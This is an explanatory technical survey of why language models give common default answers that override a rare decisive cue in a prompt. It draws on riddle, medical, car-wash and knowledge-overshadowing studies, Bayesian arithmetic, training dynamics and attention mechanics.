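# Rare Decisive Cues and Common Patterns in Language Model Reasoning

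## What it means to override a decisive cue, and how it is tested

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give the answer that fits most similar questions, even when one detail in the prompt makes it wrong. Researchers have found this error in riddles, everyday advice, medical cases and probability problems. It is easy to miss because the answer usually reads well and would be correct for a slightly different question.

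A classic dilemma in medical ethics concerns religious parents who refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child. In July 2025 Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, described an experiment in which researchers rewrote the case so that the parents had already consented. Many models still advised doctors to override a refusal that no longer existed. Mount Sinai gave no error rates, and the models are now well over a year old, so the case illustrates the error but doesn't show how common it is today.

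The parents' consent is a *decisive cue*, meaning a stated or implied detail that changes which answer is correct, however ordinary the rest of the text looks. The advice to treat the child against the parents' wishes is the *default answer*, the one a model favours because it fits most texts that resemble the prompt. The default answer *overrides* a decisive cue when the model gives that answer even though the cue rules it out.

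### Why the common answer is usually right

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training adjusts the network to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next in a vast body of writing.

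Patterns that are common in a model's training text become likely continuations, which is usually what a user wants. Texts about patients on blood thinners often mention brain bleeds because such patients do have them. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 medical questions written to break such associations. In one, the patient takes a blood thinner but has no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, still treated a bleed as possible, citing an abnormal recording of the brain's electrical activity. Kim and colleagues suspect that training on next-token prediction causes such errors, but testing finished models cannot settle whether it does.

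In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles so that the trick disappeared. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, and the solution is that Friday is the horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the solution is that Monday comes three days after Friday. Fascendini and colleagues argue that the models fail to check whether the content calls for a trick, even if following the frequent pattern is sound statistics because nearly every text that looks like a riddle has a trick answer.

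A more direct reply is that the objection uses the wrong frequency. The share of riddle-like texts with trick answers is the right figure for a reader who has not yet reached the last word. Once the reader knows that the cowboy leaves on Monday, the relevant figure is the share of such stories that need a horse called Friday, and hardly any do. The objection still holds in part for learning, because training text contains very few such stories and a model therefore has few direct examples to learn from.

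### Rare, diagnostic, salient, stated

Discussions of "rare cues" tend to conflate four properties of a detail. A detail is rare if it seldom appears in similar texts, diagnostic if it is much more probable under one answer than under another, and salient if it stands out in the text. The fourth property is whether the text states the detail or leaves the reader to infer it.

Rarity, salience and decisiveness often occur separately. "Monday" is a very common word, and only its position at the end of that riddle is rare. A patient's unusual surname is rare but normally has no bearing on the diagnosis. In a question that spread across social media in February 2026, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The short distance is stated and salient, and it suggests walking. The deciding fact, that the car has to be there too, is not stated.

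*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds some of these distinctions into its test prompts. In one scenario, the word "couch" implies a load too heavy to carry. A second version adds a clause stating that the couch is too heavy. A third instead adds a clause of matching length about the couch's light gray fabric cover. The cover is a possible *distractor*, a detail that has no bearing on the correct answer but may still draw a model towards a wrong one. If a model improves with the weight clause but not the fabric clause, the improvement comes from stating the deciding fact rather than from drawing extra attention to the couch.

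### How much a detail has to weigh

Whether a diagnostic detail ought to beat the common answer depends on how common that answer is. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, makes the comparison exact:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

Here $H_1$ and $H_2$ are competing hypotheses and $E$ is a piece of evidence. The left side is the posterior odds, the odds after seeing the evidence. The first term on the right is the prior odds, which come from the *base rates*, or how common each hypothesis is before considering the details of the case. The last term is the *likelihood ratio*, or how many times more probable the evidence is under $H_1$ than under $H_2$.

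Suppose that one in 200 patients with a certain complaint has a serious disease and the other 199 have something benign. The prior odds of serious disease are 1 to 199. A certain sign appears in 60% of serious cases and 0.1% of benign ones, so its likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.001 = 600. The posterior odds are therefore 600 to 199, which means a patient with the sign has about a 75% chance of having the serious disease. Counting patients gives the same result. Among 200,000 patients, 1,000 are seriously ill, and 600 of those show the sign. Of the 199,000 with something benign, 199 show it. So 600 of the 799 patients with the sign, or about 75%, are seriously ill.

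If the sign instead appears in 6% of benign cases and nothing else changes, the likelihood ratio falls to 10, the posterior odds to 10 to 199, and the probability of serious disease to about 5%. The common diagnosis is then more probable, and a model that gives it has made no mistake. A 5% chance may still justify a further test, depending on the test's drawbacks and the harm of missing the disease. The sign is as frequent among the seriously ill as before, so anyone who considers only that frequency will treat the two situations alike. With this base rate, a single sign needs a likelihood ratio above 199 to make the serious disease the more probable diagnosis.

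Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition of *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between two hypotheses' probabilities. In natural logarithms, the prior here is −5.3, the strong sign adds 6.4 and the weak sign adds 2.3. The total is +1.1 with the strong sign and −3.0 with the weak one. A positive total means the hypothesis in the ratio's numerator is more probable, and a negative total means the other is. Bayes' rule weights the prior and the evidence equally in this sum, but a model may give too little weight to either.

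Some decisive cues need no arithmetic. A true statement that the parents have consented has a likelihood of zero if they are still refusing, so it rules out refusal however strongly the prior favored it.

### The Einstellung effect in people

Psychologists have described a similar failure in humans, the *Einstellung effect* (from a German word for a mental set), in which fixation on a familiar method or answer blocks a better one. In 1942 Abraham Luchins asked volunteers to measure out water using jugs of fixed sizes. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives some of the problems. In one, volunteers had to obtain 100 units using jugs of 21, 127 and 3 units, which they could do by filling the largest jug, pouring off 21 and then pouring off 3 twice. After several problems with the same solution, Luchins asked for 20 units from jugs of 23, 49 and 3. Many people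 used 49 − 23 − 3 − 3, although 23 − 3 is enough.

Luchins then set a problem that looked the same but that only a shorter method could solve. Many volunteers called it impossible. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet point out in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* that a control group who had skipped the earlier problems solved it quickly. The control group's success shows that the problem was easy and that experience had made it hard for the others.

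Bilalić and colleagues found the same thing in strong chess players. They set up a position with two ways to win, a famous five-move checkmate and a less familiar one in three moves, and asked players for the shortest. Half of the International Masters found the three-move win, as did 18% of the Masters, one level down, and none of the Candidate Masters below them. When the researchers moved one piece so that the famous checkmate no longer worked, all of these players found the short win. The researchers estimated that the familiar solution lowered a player's performance by about three standard deviations of playing strength. Eye tracking suggested that this solution held the players' attention. They said they were searching for alternatives, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares that mattered for the checkmate they already had. Bilalić and colleagues see this as the downside of a normally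 efficient mechanism, relying on what worked before to deal quickly with familiar situations.

Kim and colleagues apply the term to language models, as do Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *MedEinst*, a set of paired medical cases. The term makes a substantive claim about behaviour, that exposure to a familiar pattern makes a model worse at a variant of it. Fascendini and colleagues have fairly direct evidence for this. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more often it failed the altered version. The analogy with people does not establish that the mechanism is the same. A model has no gaze to track, and its "experience" is training on a large part of the written record, whereas Luchins's volunteers had a handful of practice problems.

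The chess results also fit the analogy less well than they first seem to, because players who settled for the five-move checkmate still won the game, whereas an override is a wrong answer. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tested 17 experts and 17 novices. When the familiar move was good but second best, 8 of the 17 players in each group chose it. In three other positions, a defending piece made the familiar checkmating move a blunder. That piece was a decisive cue, a single detail that defeats a familiar pattern. No expert played the move, and most novices avoided it. A closer human parallel may be a 1949 experiment on playing cards that Bilalić and colleagues mention, in which people who saw a black three of hearts for as long as a second often reported a red one.

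People and models erred in opposite directions on the riddles. The nine models in Fascendini and colleagues' experiment solved 84.9% of the genuine riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones, while 100 human adults solved 50.5% and 80.5%. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that people choose their strategy more flexibly. That may be true, but the models were also probably more familiar with the riddles. One model could complete 43% of the genuine riddles almost word for word from their openings, whereas participants already knew the riddle in only 8 of 600 human trials, which the researchers discarded. The people therefore had no learned answer to override. The models also answered without the extended reasoning that many current systems carry out first, so the 50.7% is weak evidence of how those systems perform when they use it.

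### Paired tests

Researchers check for an override with a *paired test*, which uses two versions of a prompt that differ only in the decisive cue and have different correct answers. The two cowboy riddles are such a pair. One wrong answer to a single prompt is not enough evidence, because the model may know too little about the subject. In a pair, the topic and phrasing stay the same, so they cannot explain why a model gets one version right and the other wrong.

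Good pairs are hard to write. Fascendini and colleagues found while scoring that some of their genuine riddles had sensible literal answers and some altered ones had valid inventive answers, so they accepted any answer that logically solved the problem. Li and colleagues screened their pairs before running any model. They kept a scenario only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the right action in each version and the edit reversed that action. For example, changing the single word "couch" to "lamp" reverses the right action.

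Chen and colleagues score their medical pairs by the bias trap rate, or *trap rate*. This is the share of pairs in which the model repeats its answer to the ordinary version on the altered version, counting only pairs whose ordinary version it answers correctly. Suppose a model diagnoses 80 of 100 ordinary cases correctly. On the altered versions of those 80, it repeats the original diagnosis 20 times, gives the correct new one 50 times and names a third disease 10 times. Its trap rate is 20 / 80, or 25%. The 10 diagnoses of a third disease are errors but not overrides, so they don't count toward the 20. Across the 15 language models they tested, the trap rate ranged from about 37% to 66%.

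Counting only the pairs whose ordinary version the model solved ensures that it can diagnose that version, but doesn't show that the altered version is equally easy. Luchins's control group showed this for the water jugs, but the equivalent control here would be a copy of the model that had skipped its training, which nobody can supply. The restriction also means that each model is scored on a different set of pairs. The trap rate leaves out the opposite error as well, because a model that names the alarming disease in both versions gets the ordinary one wrong, and the pair is not counted.

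Li and colleagues use a measure that counts both errors. Their pairs turn on a condition, often an unstated one, that requires a particular action. The car has to be at the car wash, for instance, so its owner must drive. Let $p_A$ be the rate at which a model picks that action when the condition is present, and $p_R$ the rate at which it picks the same action when an edit has removed the condition, say because the person only wants to buy a gift card there. *Selectivity* is the difference:

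$$S = p_A - p_R$$

The shortfall $1 - p_A$ is the rate at which the model misses the condition. The rate $p_R$ measures *over-application*, which is acting as if a condition held when it has been removed. A test that contains only prompts where the condition holds sees $p_A$ and nothing else. Four invented models show what this hides:

| Invented model | $p_A$ (one-sided score) | $p_R$ (over-application) | $S$ |
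|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the cautious action | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Cautious most of the time | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Usually follows the condition | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Always gives the default answer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first model ranks first on the one-sided test with a perfect score, although its answer never depends on the condition. Its selectivity is zero, the same as that of the model that always answers "walk". The third model is the only one of the four that is mostly right in both versions, yet it ranks third on the one-sided test. Li and colleagues found that one-sided accuracy also overstated the performance of all ten real models they scored this way.

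$S$ can be converted to ordinary accuracy by averaging the share of correct answers over the two versions, which gives $(1 + S)/2$. Zero selectivity therefore corresponds to 50% accuracy, which is chance level. But models with the same $S$ can make different errors. A model with $p_A = 1.00$ and $p_R = 0.40$ has an $S$ of 0.60, as does one with $p_A = 0.60$ and $p_R = 0.00$, but the first over-applies the condition and the second misses it. A remedy that helps one could easily harm the other, so results should include $p_A$ and $p_R$ as well as $S$.

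Researchers usually estimate these rates by giving a model the same prompt several times and counting its answers. For models whose internal numbers they could inspect, Li and colleagues also appended a short marker that announces a final answer, read off the probabilities the model assigned to "walk" and "drive" at that point, and subtracted the logarithm of the "drive" probability from that of the "walk" probability. Zero means the two words are equally probable, and +2 means "walk" is about seven times as probable as "drive". This method can detect a cue that moves a model from +8 to +3, a large shift that counting answers would hardly show because the model would say "walk" nearly every time in both cases.

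## How training frequency creates default answers

The usual explanation for "walk" as the default in the car wash question is that most writing about 50-metre trips is about walking. Training text also contains plenty of people driving to car washes, so a full explanation has to include why the first association outweighs the second.

### From counts to a default

Each training step changes the network's weights slightly to reduce a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token.

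Suppose a shared phrase appears with a detail $a$ and the answer $Y_a$ in 100 training sentences for every one in which it appears with a detail $b$ and the answer $Y_b$. Suppose also that the network at first responds only to the shared phrase. Each sentence pushes up the probability of its own answer in proportion to the error, which is 1 minus the probability the network gave that answer. The common sentences push $Y_a$ up and the rare one pushes it down, until its probability settles at 100/101, or about 99%. The pushes cancel at that point because 100 errors of 1/101 equal one error of 100/101.

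At this point the network has learned the base rate but nothing about the detail. It still has to learn that $b$ leads to $Y_b$, and the signal for that is weak. A rare sentence produces an error of 99%, but only one sentence in 101 is rare, so the average push is about 0.0098 per sentence. If the two kinds were equally common, the network would settle at 50% and the average push would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, about 25 times as strong. Real training programs rescale their adjustments, so the ratio may differ in practice, but the arithmetic shows why a network tends to learn a default before its exception.

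Once $b$ is in the text, the loss is lowest when the model gives $Y_b$ a probability of 1, however rare $b$ is. If an override persists through training, it must therefore have another cause, such as too few examples of the exception or a network that applies the common pattern to it.

McCoy and colleagues showed early on, in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), that such probabilities affect even mechanical tasks. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher, where the likelihood of the message shouldn't matter. GPT-4 got 51% right when the message was a probable word sequence and 13% when it was improbable. In a 2024 follow-up, the same group found that OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did much better but still made more errors on improbable outputs. The group couldn't control the training frequencies in either experiment, so other researchers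 built their own training text.

### Knowledge overshadowing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, named the error *knowledge overshadowing*: a frequent condition in a prompt determines the output as if the rarer condition were absent. If a prompt contains conditions $A$ and $B$, and $y$ is the continuation, then $A$ overshadows $B$ when

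$$p(y \mid AB) \approx p(y \mid A)$$

In a request for outstanding female AI scientists, $A$ is "AI scientist" and $B$ is "female". Overshadowing is an error only if $B$ is relevant to the answer, because the formula also holds when a model rightly ignores an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of a couch.

Zhang and colleagues first put such requests to Olmo-7B, an open model with public training text, without training it further. Its list of female AI scientists included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The researchers counted 431 relevant mentions of men in the training text and none of women. When asked who was *not* the physicist known for the theory of relativity, the model answered Einstein, although affirmative mentions outnumbered negated ones by only 11,365 to 7,265, or about 1.6 to 1. These are a few hand-picked prompts with no error rates, but the Einstein case suggests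 that a common pattern can lead to a wrong answer even without a large imbalance.

For a controlled test, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five models, which means they trained existing models further, on invented facts that the models could not have seen before. The questions concerned the dates and places of events, people's genders, and negated statements. In each set, one kind of example outnumbered the other by between 10 and 100 to 1. The researchers then measured the relative hallucination rate,

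$$R = \frac{HR}{RR}$$

where $HR$ is the rate at which a model gives the frequent answer to the rare kind of prompt, and $RR$ is the rate at which it gives that answer where it is correct. If a model recalls 90% of the common facts and gives the common answer to 45% of the rare prompts, $R$ is 50%. This is close in spirit to the trap rate, although it divides two overall rates and doesn't follow individual pairs.

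Some of the results, in percent:

| Model and task | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, event dates | 16.5 | 19.4 | 21.6 | 26.3 |
| Phi-2 (2.8 billion parameters), event dates | 23.1 | 37.5 | 42.8 | 50.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, event dates | 45.7 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, negation | 72.7 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |

### The log-linear law

Much of the same team then looked for a formula. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, which let them count every association exactly. They varied one quantity at a time and fitted three lines:

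$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c}, \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

$P$ is relative popularity, $m/n$, where $m$ is the number of training examples of the common association and $n$ is the number for the rare one. $L$ is relative length, the total number of tokens in the shared text and the distinguishing detail, divided by the number in the detail. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the shared words count as 6 tokens and "singer" as 1, so $L$ is 7. $S$ is the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in the model. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the slopes of the fitted lines, and $P_c$, $L_c$ and $S_c$ are the values at which those lines reach zero. The experiments covered popularity ratios from 2 to 100, length ratios from 1 to 100, and models from 160 million to 13 billion parameters.

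In the table's Phi-2 row, for example, $R$ rises from 23.1% at 10:1 to 50.1% at 100:1. The ratio increases tenfold, so $\alpha$ is 27.0 percentage points with base-10 logarithms. Solving 23.1 = 27.0 × log(10/$P_c$) gives a $P_c$ of about 1.4. With these values, the line gives 34% at 25:1 and 42% at 50:1, compared with observed rates of 37.5% and 42.8%. A $P_c$ close to 1 makes sense because it means the error disappears when the two kinds of example are about equally common.

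For negation, the same calculation gives a slope of only 10.3 points and a $P_c$ of about one in a million. At equal numbers of examples, the line still predicts a rate of 62%. That extrapolation goes well beyond the data, but it suggests that models miss "not" for reasons that have little to do with how often it appears. The formula also has no ceiling, but real rates cannot exceed 100%, which Llama-2-7B had already reached at 100:1 in the 2024 experiments on random tokens.

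Zhang and colleagues tested the law by using the lines fitted on random tokens to predict the rates of models fine-tuned on natural-language tasks, including logic and arithmetic. The average relative error was 8.0%, so for a true rate of 50% the prediction would typically miss by about 4 percentage points. This is good evidence that frequency drives the models' errors when researchers control the data. The law is harder to apply to an ordinary chatbot because nobody can count every way a large body of text expresses a fact.

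The length term matters for decisive cues because they are often only a word or two in a long, otherwise ordinary description. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o in one sentence that the cat in Schrödinger's box was dead, it put the chance of finding the cat alive at 0%. When a longer description of the apparatus surrounded the word "dead", it answered 50%, as in the original thought experiment. This example is one prompt on a 2024 model, so the support for the length term comes mainly from the random-token experiments.

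The evidence on size is weaker than the formula suggests. Larger models did worse in the fine-tuning table, but Llama, Phi and Pythia differ in much more than size. Within the Pythia family, the average rate in the 2024 experiments on random tokens was 77.3% for the 160-million-parameter model and 82.1% for one about 17 times larger. At a ratio of 100:1, however, the smaller model had the higher rate, at 95.8% compared with 92.7%.

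Both papers explain overshadowing as over-generalisation. They derive an upper bound on a model's error on the common association and show that it shrinks as that association becomes more frequent and the shared text gets longer. This is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because a tighter bound on the common cases doesn't by itself imply errors on the rare ones. The 2024 experiments support the hypothesis more directly. In them, overshadowing increased with stronger weight decay, a standard training penalty that keeps weights small and helps a network generalise.

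### Learning the rule before its exception

If the signal for an exception is weak, a model should pass through a stage in which it has learned the common rule and applies it even to the exceptions. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) observed models in this stage in *Copying Before Suppression*. Their simplest task uses sequences of three symbols. Usually the three differ and the correct answer is a copy of the last one, so $[x, y, z]$ leads to $z$. In a small share of sequences, the last symbol repeats the first. This repetition is a decisive cue that overrides the copying rule and makes the middle symbol the correct answer, so $[a, b, a]$ leads to $b$.

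Dahiya and Blondin trained small networks on mixtures in which 90% to 98% of the sequences followed the copying rule. Random guessing would get 2% of the exceptions right with 50 possible symbols and 1% with 100. A network that has learned only to copy the last symbol gets none of them right. All ten training runs fell below chance in this way.

The researchers also replaced the repeated symbol with a different one at various points in training to see how this changed the network's preference for $b$ over $a$. Early in training, the replacement increased the preference, as one would expect if the final $a$ only prompted the network to copy it. Later, the replacement reduced the preference, presumably because the network had learned to use the repetition as the sign that the exception applied. Nine of the ten runs showed this reversal.

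The recovery is easier to time in Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with Mary, the name that appears once. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the correct name above the repeated one in only 31.7% of prompts, where chance is 50%. Its accuracy was recovering by step 3,000 and ended near 100%. Its average loss on ordinary text fell throughout, so this usual measure of progress did not reveal the problem.

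Part of the recovery came from a single attention head, a component that passes information from one position in the text to another. In the finished model, this head responds to the second "John" and lowers that name's probability. It directed 0.9% of its attention there at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000. Dahiya and Blondin copied only the finished head's weights into the step-2,000 model, which raised accuracy from 31.7% to 68.7%. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 raised accuracy only to 36.3%. The model therefore had yet to learn the suppression at step 2,000, rather than having learned a weak version of it.

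How often the exception appears affects whether a model learns it at all. In another experiment, Dahiya and Blondin mixed sentences of the Mary-and-John type into ordinary text and trained for 40,000 steps:

- With none added, accuracy on unfamiliar names ended at 28.3%.
- With 5% added, accuracy in the main run was 45.7% at step 2,000 and ended at 90.3%.
- With 30% added, there was no dip, but accuracy on unfamiliar names ended at only 75.7%, even though the model got every familiar name right.

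Even a 5% frequency is far higher than that of most cues in this subject, and the models were small. The dip is also only in the relative probability of the two names. At the dip's lowest point, neither name was the Pythia model's most probable next word in nearly 99% of prompts. A test on subject–verb agreement showed no comparable reversal, so not every exception follows this pattern. It is still unclear why copying develops first, though the weak signal from rare examples is a plausible reason.

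### Known facts that lose to an association

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) asks whether competition between common and rare associations could explain errors in commercial models. Its opening theorem assumes that a prompt activates two associations, one that leads to the correct answer and a more common one that leads to a shortcut answer. The theorem gives a rough lower bound on how many times more probable the shortcut answer is than the correct one. The bound is the ratio of the common association's training frequency to the rare one's, multiplied by the ratio of how strongly each leads to its answer. If the common association is also at least as strong as the rare one, the shortcut answer is more probable.

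That result depends largely on the assumption that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two associations. In Bayes' rule, this sets the likelihood ratio to 1, so the prior odds alone determine the outcome. The theorem therefore describes what happens if a model gives the cue no weight, but doesn't explain why it would. Hu and colleagues also give a version in which the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of each association by up to a factor $B$. The shortcut is then certain to have the greater weight if its frequency advantage exceeds $B^2$. If $B$ is 10, an advantage of more than 100 to 1 is enough.

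The experiment used 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a career that fits both scientists and adds a fact that rules one out. One describes a theoretical physicist who gave a prestigious lecture and belonged to the Royal Society but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and the options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. Einstein won the prize, so the answer is Witten. The models saw only the question and the two names, and had no web access.

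| Model | Errors with little or no reasoning | Errors with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.2% |

Newer models have since replaced the models tested, and Gemini's score may be too high because it helped write the questions. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, there were no errors in six of the eight settings, and the highest error rate was 3.4%.

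Hu and colleagues also asked each model separate questions about the deciding fact for each candidate, such as whether Einstein won the prize and whether Witten did. With little reasoning, Claude answered both questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of its errors, so in most of its mistakes the model could state the facts it needed but didn't apply them when choosing.

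In all eight settings, among pairs where a model knew exactly one of the two facts, errors were more common when it lacked the fact that eliminates the wrong candidate than when it lacked the fact that clears the right one. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the error rates were 46% and 32%. In other settings the gap was as small as 2 points, and the largest gap, 32 points for Gemini, is based on only 66 questions. The pattern is consistent with the idea that models favour a wrong answer until something rules it out.

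Another result fits the frequency account less well. Models erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, again in all eight settings, whereas they should err more often if raw frequency decided the answer. DeepSeek without reasoning erred 35% of the time when the wrong candidate was more famous and 41% when not. Hu and colleagues conclude that the pull comes from specific associations, such as a scientist's link to an award or a university, and not from fame. Another possible explanation is that models know more about famous people, including the facts that rule them out. Measuring the training frequencies, which are central to the theorem, could help separate these explanations, but they remain unmeasured because the models' training text is not public.

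### Related words and impossible events

A default can also arise without a frequent association. Text rarely describes a brake giving out a parking ticket, but "brake" and "parking ticket" both appear in writing about cars. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this kind of relatedness misleads models about what is possible. It compared the probabilities that models gave to two sentences, one in which an explorer gives a car a parking ticket, which is unlikely but possible, and one in which a brake does, which is impossible.

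The experiment tested models, including members of the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, on 154 such pairs in English and 57 in Mandarin. When the impossible word was related to the topic and the possible word was not, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. They did much better when the impossible word was unrelated, as with a parking ticket from a stamp. In the English pairs, relatedness still had an effect after a statistical analysis accounted for how typical each event was and how common each word was.

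Michaelov and colleagues then tested ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, throughout training. On most comparisons, the models improved with training, and the largest finished with the best scores. But on the explorer-and-brake comparison, no model ever rose above chance, and the larger ones, if anything, got worse with training.

Twelve billion parameters is small by current standards, and these were base models, trained to continue text but not to answer questions. A sentence's probability also reflects how well its words suit the topic, so a high value doesn't mean the model would call the event possible if asked. The result does show that next-token training at these sizes leaves a bias towards on-topic words that can outweigh an event's impossibility, and later training or explicit reasoning has to correct for this bias.

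### Rare answers that a model can still produce

Hou and Tang (2026) reported evidence in *Many Solutions, One Answer* that a model can retain answers it rarely gives. They gave models puzzles in which five items each take a different one of five values, and a list of exclusions leaves two, four or six valid arrangements. They ran each puzzle 32 times. On puzzles with six solutions, a model's most frequent solution made up 58% to 72% of its valid answers, compared with about 26% expected if the model chose evenly among the six.

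The researchers then added clues that ruled out all but one solution. Without clues, solutions that came last in a simple alphabetical search made up 4% to 10% of the models' answers. When the clues pointed to those solutions, the models produced them 95% to 100% of the time. On logic puzzles in ordinary language, success with clues ranged from 77% to 100%, and the three main models' success rates for their favoured and less favoured solutions differed by at most 2 percentage points. Leaving an earlier answer in the conversation made one model, OLMo, 15 to 33 percentage points more likely to repeat it, but changed its success with clues to other solutions by less than one point.

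Here "rare" means rarely generated, not rare in training. Hou and Tang could predict many of the favourite solutions from the order in which a methodical search would try the values. Reversing that order in the prompt added 42 to 49 percentage points to the probability of the solution that the new order favoured. These preferences depend a good deal on how the puzzle is laid out and may have little to do with training frequency. The clues also made the puzzles easier, so success shows that a model can reach a solution with help, but not that it had already considered that solution.

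Even so, the finding agrees with two others. Hu and colleagues' models had learned most of the facts they failed to use, and Zhang and colleagues recovered some overshadowed answers without retraining, using a decoding method that subtracts the default's influence. A low probability for the correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. But Hou and Tang's clues stated outright where particular items go, and nothing about the favoured solution made it look like the expected reply. In a paired test, the decisive cue is already in the prompt, and an override means that the cue did not have the effect those clues had.

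## How attention picks out one detail, and what crowds it out

A model forms its answer at the end of the prompt, which may be thousands of tokens after the decisive cue. The cue's content reaches that point through *attention*, which takes a weighted average over earlier tokens, so a cue with very little weight is unlikely to affect the answer.

### One cue's share of the average

An attention head computes three lists of numbers for every token. The key works like a label, the value holds the content that the head can pass on, and the query works like a search term. At each position, the head compares that position's query with the keys of the tokens so far, which gives each token $i$ a score $s_i$. It then turns the scores into weights:

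$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The weights add up to 1. The head's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose that one token carries the cue and scores $s + m$, while $n$ other tokens all score $s$. The cue's share is then

$$a_{\text{cue}} = \frac{e^{s+m}}{e^{s+m} + n e^{s}} = \frac{1}{1 + n e^{-m}}$$

With $m = 5$, the cue counts as much as $e^5$, or about 148, ordinary tokens. As the amount of other text grows, the same cue's share of the weight falls from about 60% when $n$ is 100 to 13% when $n$ is 1,000 and 0.15% when $n$ is 100,000.

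To keep half of the weight, the cue needs a margin of $m = \ln n$, which is 4.6 for 100 competitors, 6.9 for 1,000 and 11.5 for 100,000. Each tenfold increase in length requires only 2.3 more points of score, so a network that has learned to score the right token very highly can handle a lot of text.

Tokens that resemble the cue reduce its attention weight much more than ordinary tokens do. If the cue scores 10 points above each of 1,000 ordinary tokens, it gets about 96% of the weight. Adding ten tokens that score only 1 point below the cue cuts its share to about 21%, because those ten take as much weight as 81,000 ordinary tokens would.

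Real networks differ from this sketch in several ways. They have many heads in each of many layers, and one head that attends to the cue may be enough. An earlier layer can also copy the cue's content to a nearby token, where a later layer can read it. Scores also vary among ordinary tokens, and training can make attention very sharp, as it did for the name-suppressing head in Pythia.

A network doesn't always learn such sharp selection. *State Space Attention* (2026) describes a small model that could read the whole of each passage but gave the same answer to different questions about it. It got 8 of 64 questions right across eight passages, the score it would get if its one fixed answer for each passage were right once. Another training run produced a model that got all 64 right. The first model hadn't learned to use the question to select the relevant part of the passage. Forgetting doesn't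 explain its errors, because both models had the full text available.

A large attention weight doesn't prove that a token influenced the answer. The effect depends on the weight multiplied by what the token's value contributes. A token with 60% of the weight whose value would add 0.1 to the log-odds of an answer contributes 0.06, while a token with 5% of the weight whose value would add 40 contributes 2. Later layers can also cancel a head's output or leave it unused. Researchers still need a paired test to find out whether a cue matters.

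### Finding a detail that shares no words with the question

Early tests of long-text reading hid one sentence, the "needle", in a long document and asked a question about it. In the best-known result from that period, *Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2024), models did worse when the relevant information was in the middle of the input than when it was near the start or end. Later models nearly solved the simple needle test, but the test was easy because the question usually repeated words from the needle and the needle was unrelated to the text around it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) pointed out that an unrelated needle is easier to retrieve. The share formula also implies this, since an out-of-place sentence has few close competitors.

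*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that removes the words shared by the question and the needle. One needle mentions that a character called Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question asks which character cannot eat brandade. Brandade is a dish of salt cod, so the answer is Stuart, but an attention head that matches "brandade" against the text will find nothing. The model has to connect brandade to fish and fish to veganism to identify the needle as relevant. This is much closer to how decisive cues appear, since they rarely share words with the question.

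GPT-4o, one of the better models, scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Most of the others fell below half of their short-text scores at that length. Scores dropped further when Modarressi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence that repeated the question's keyword.

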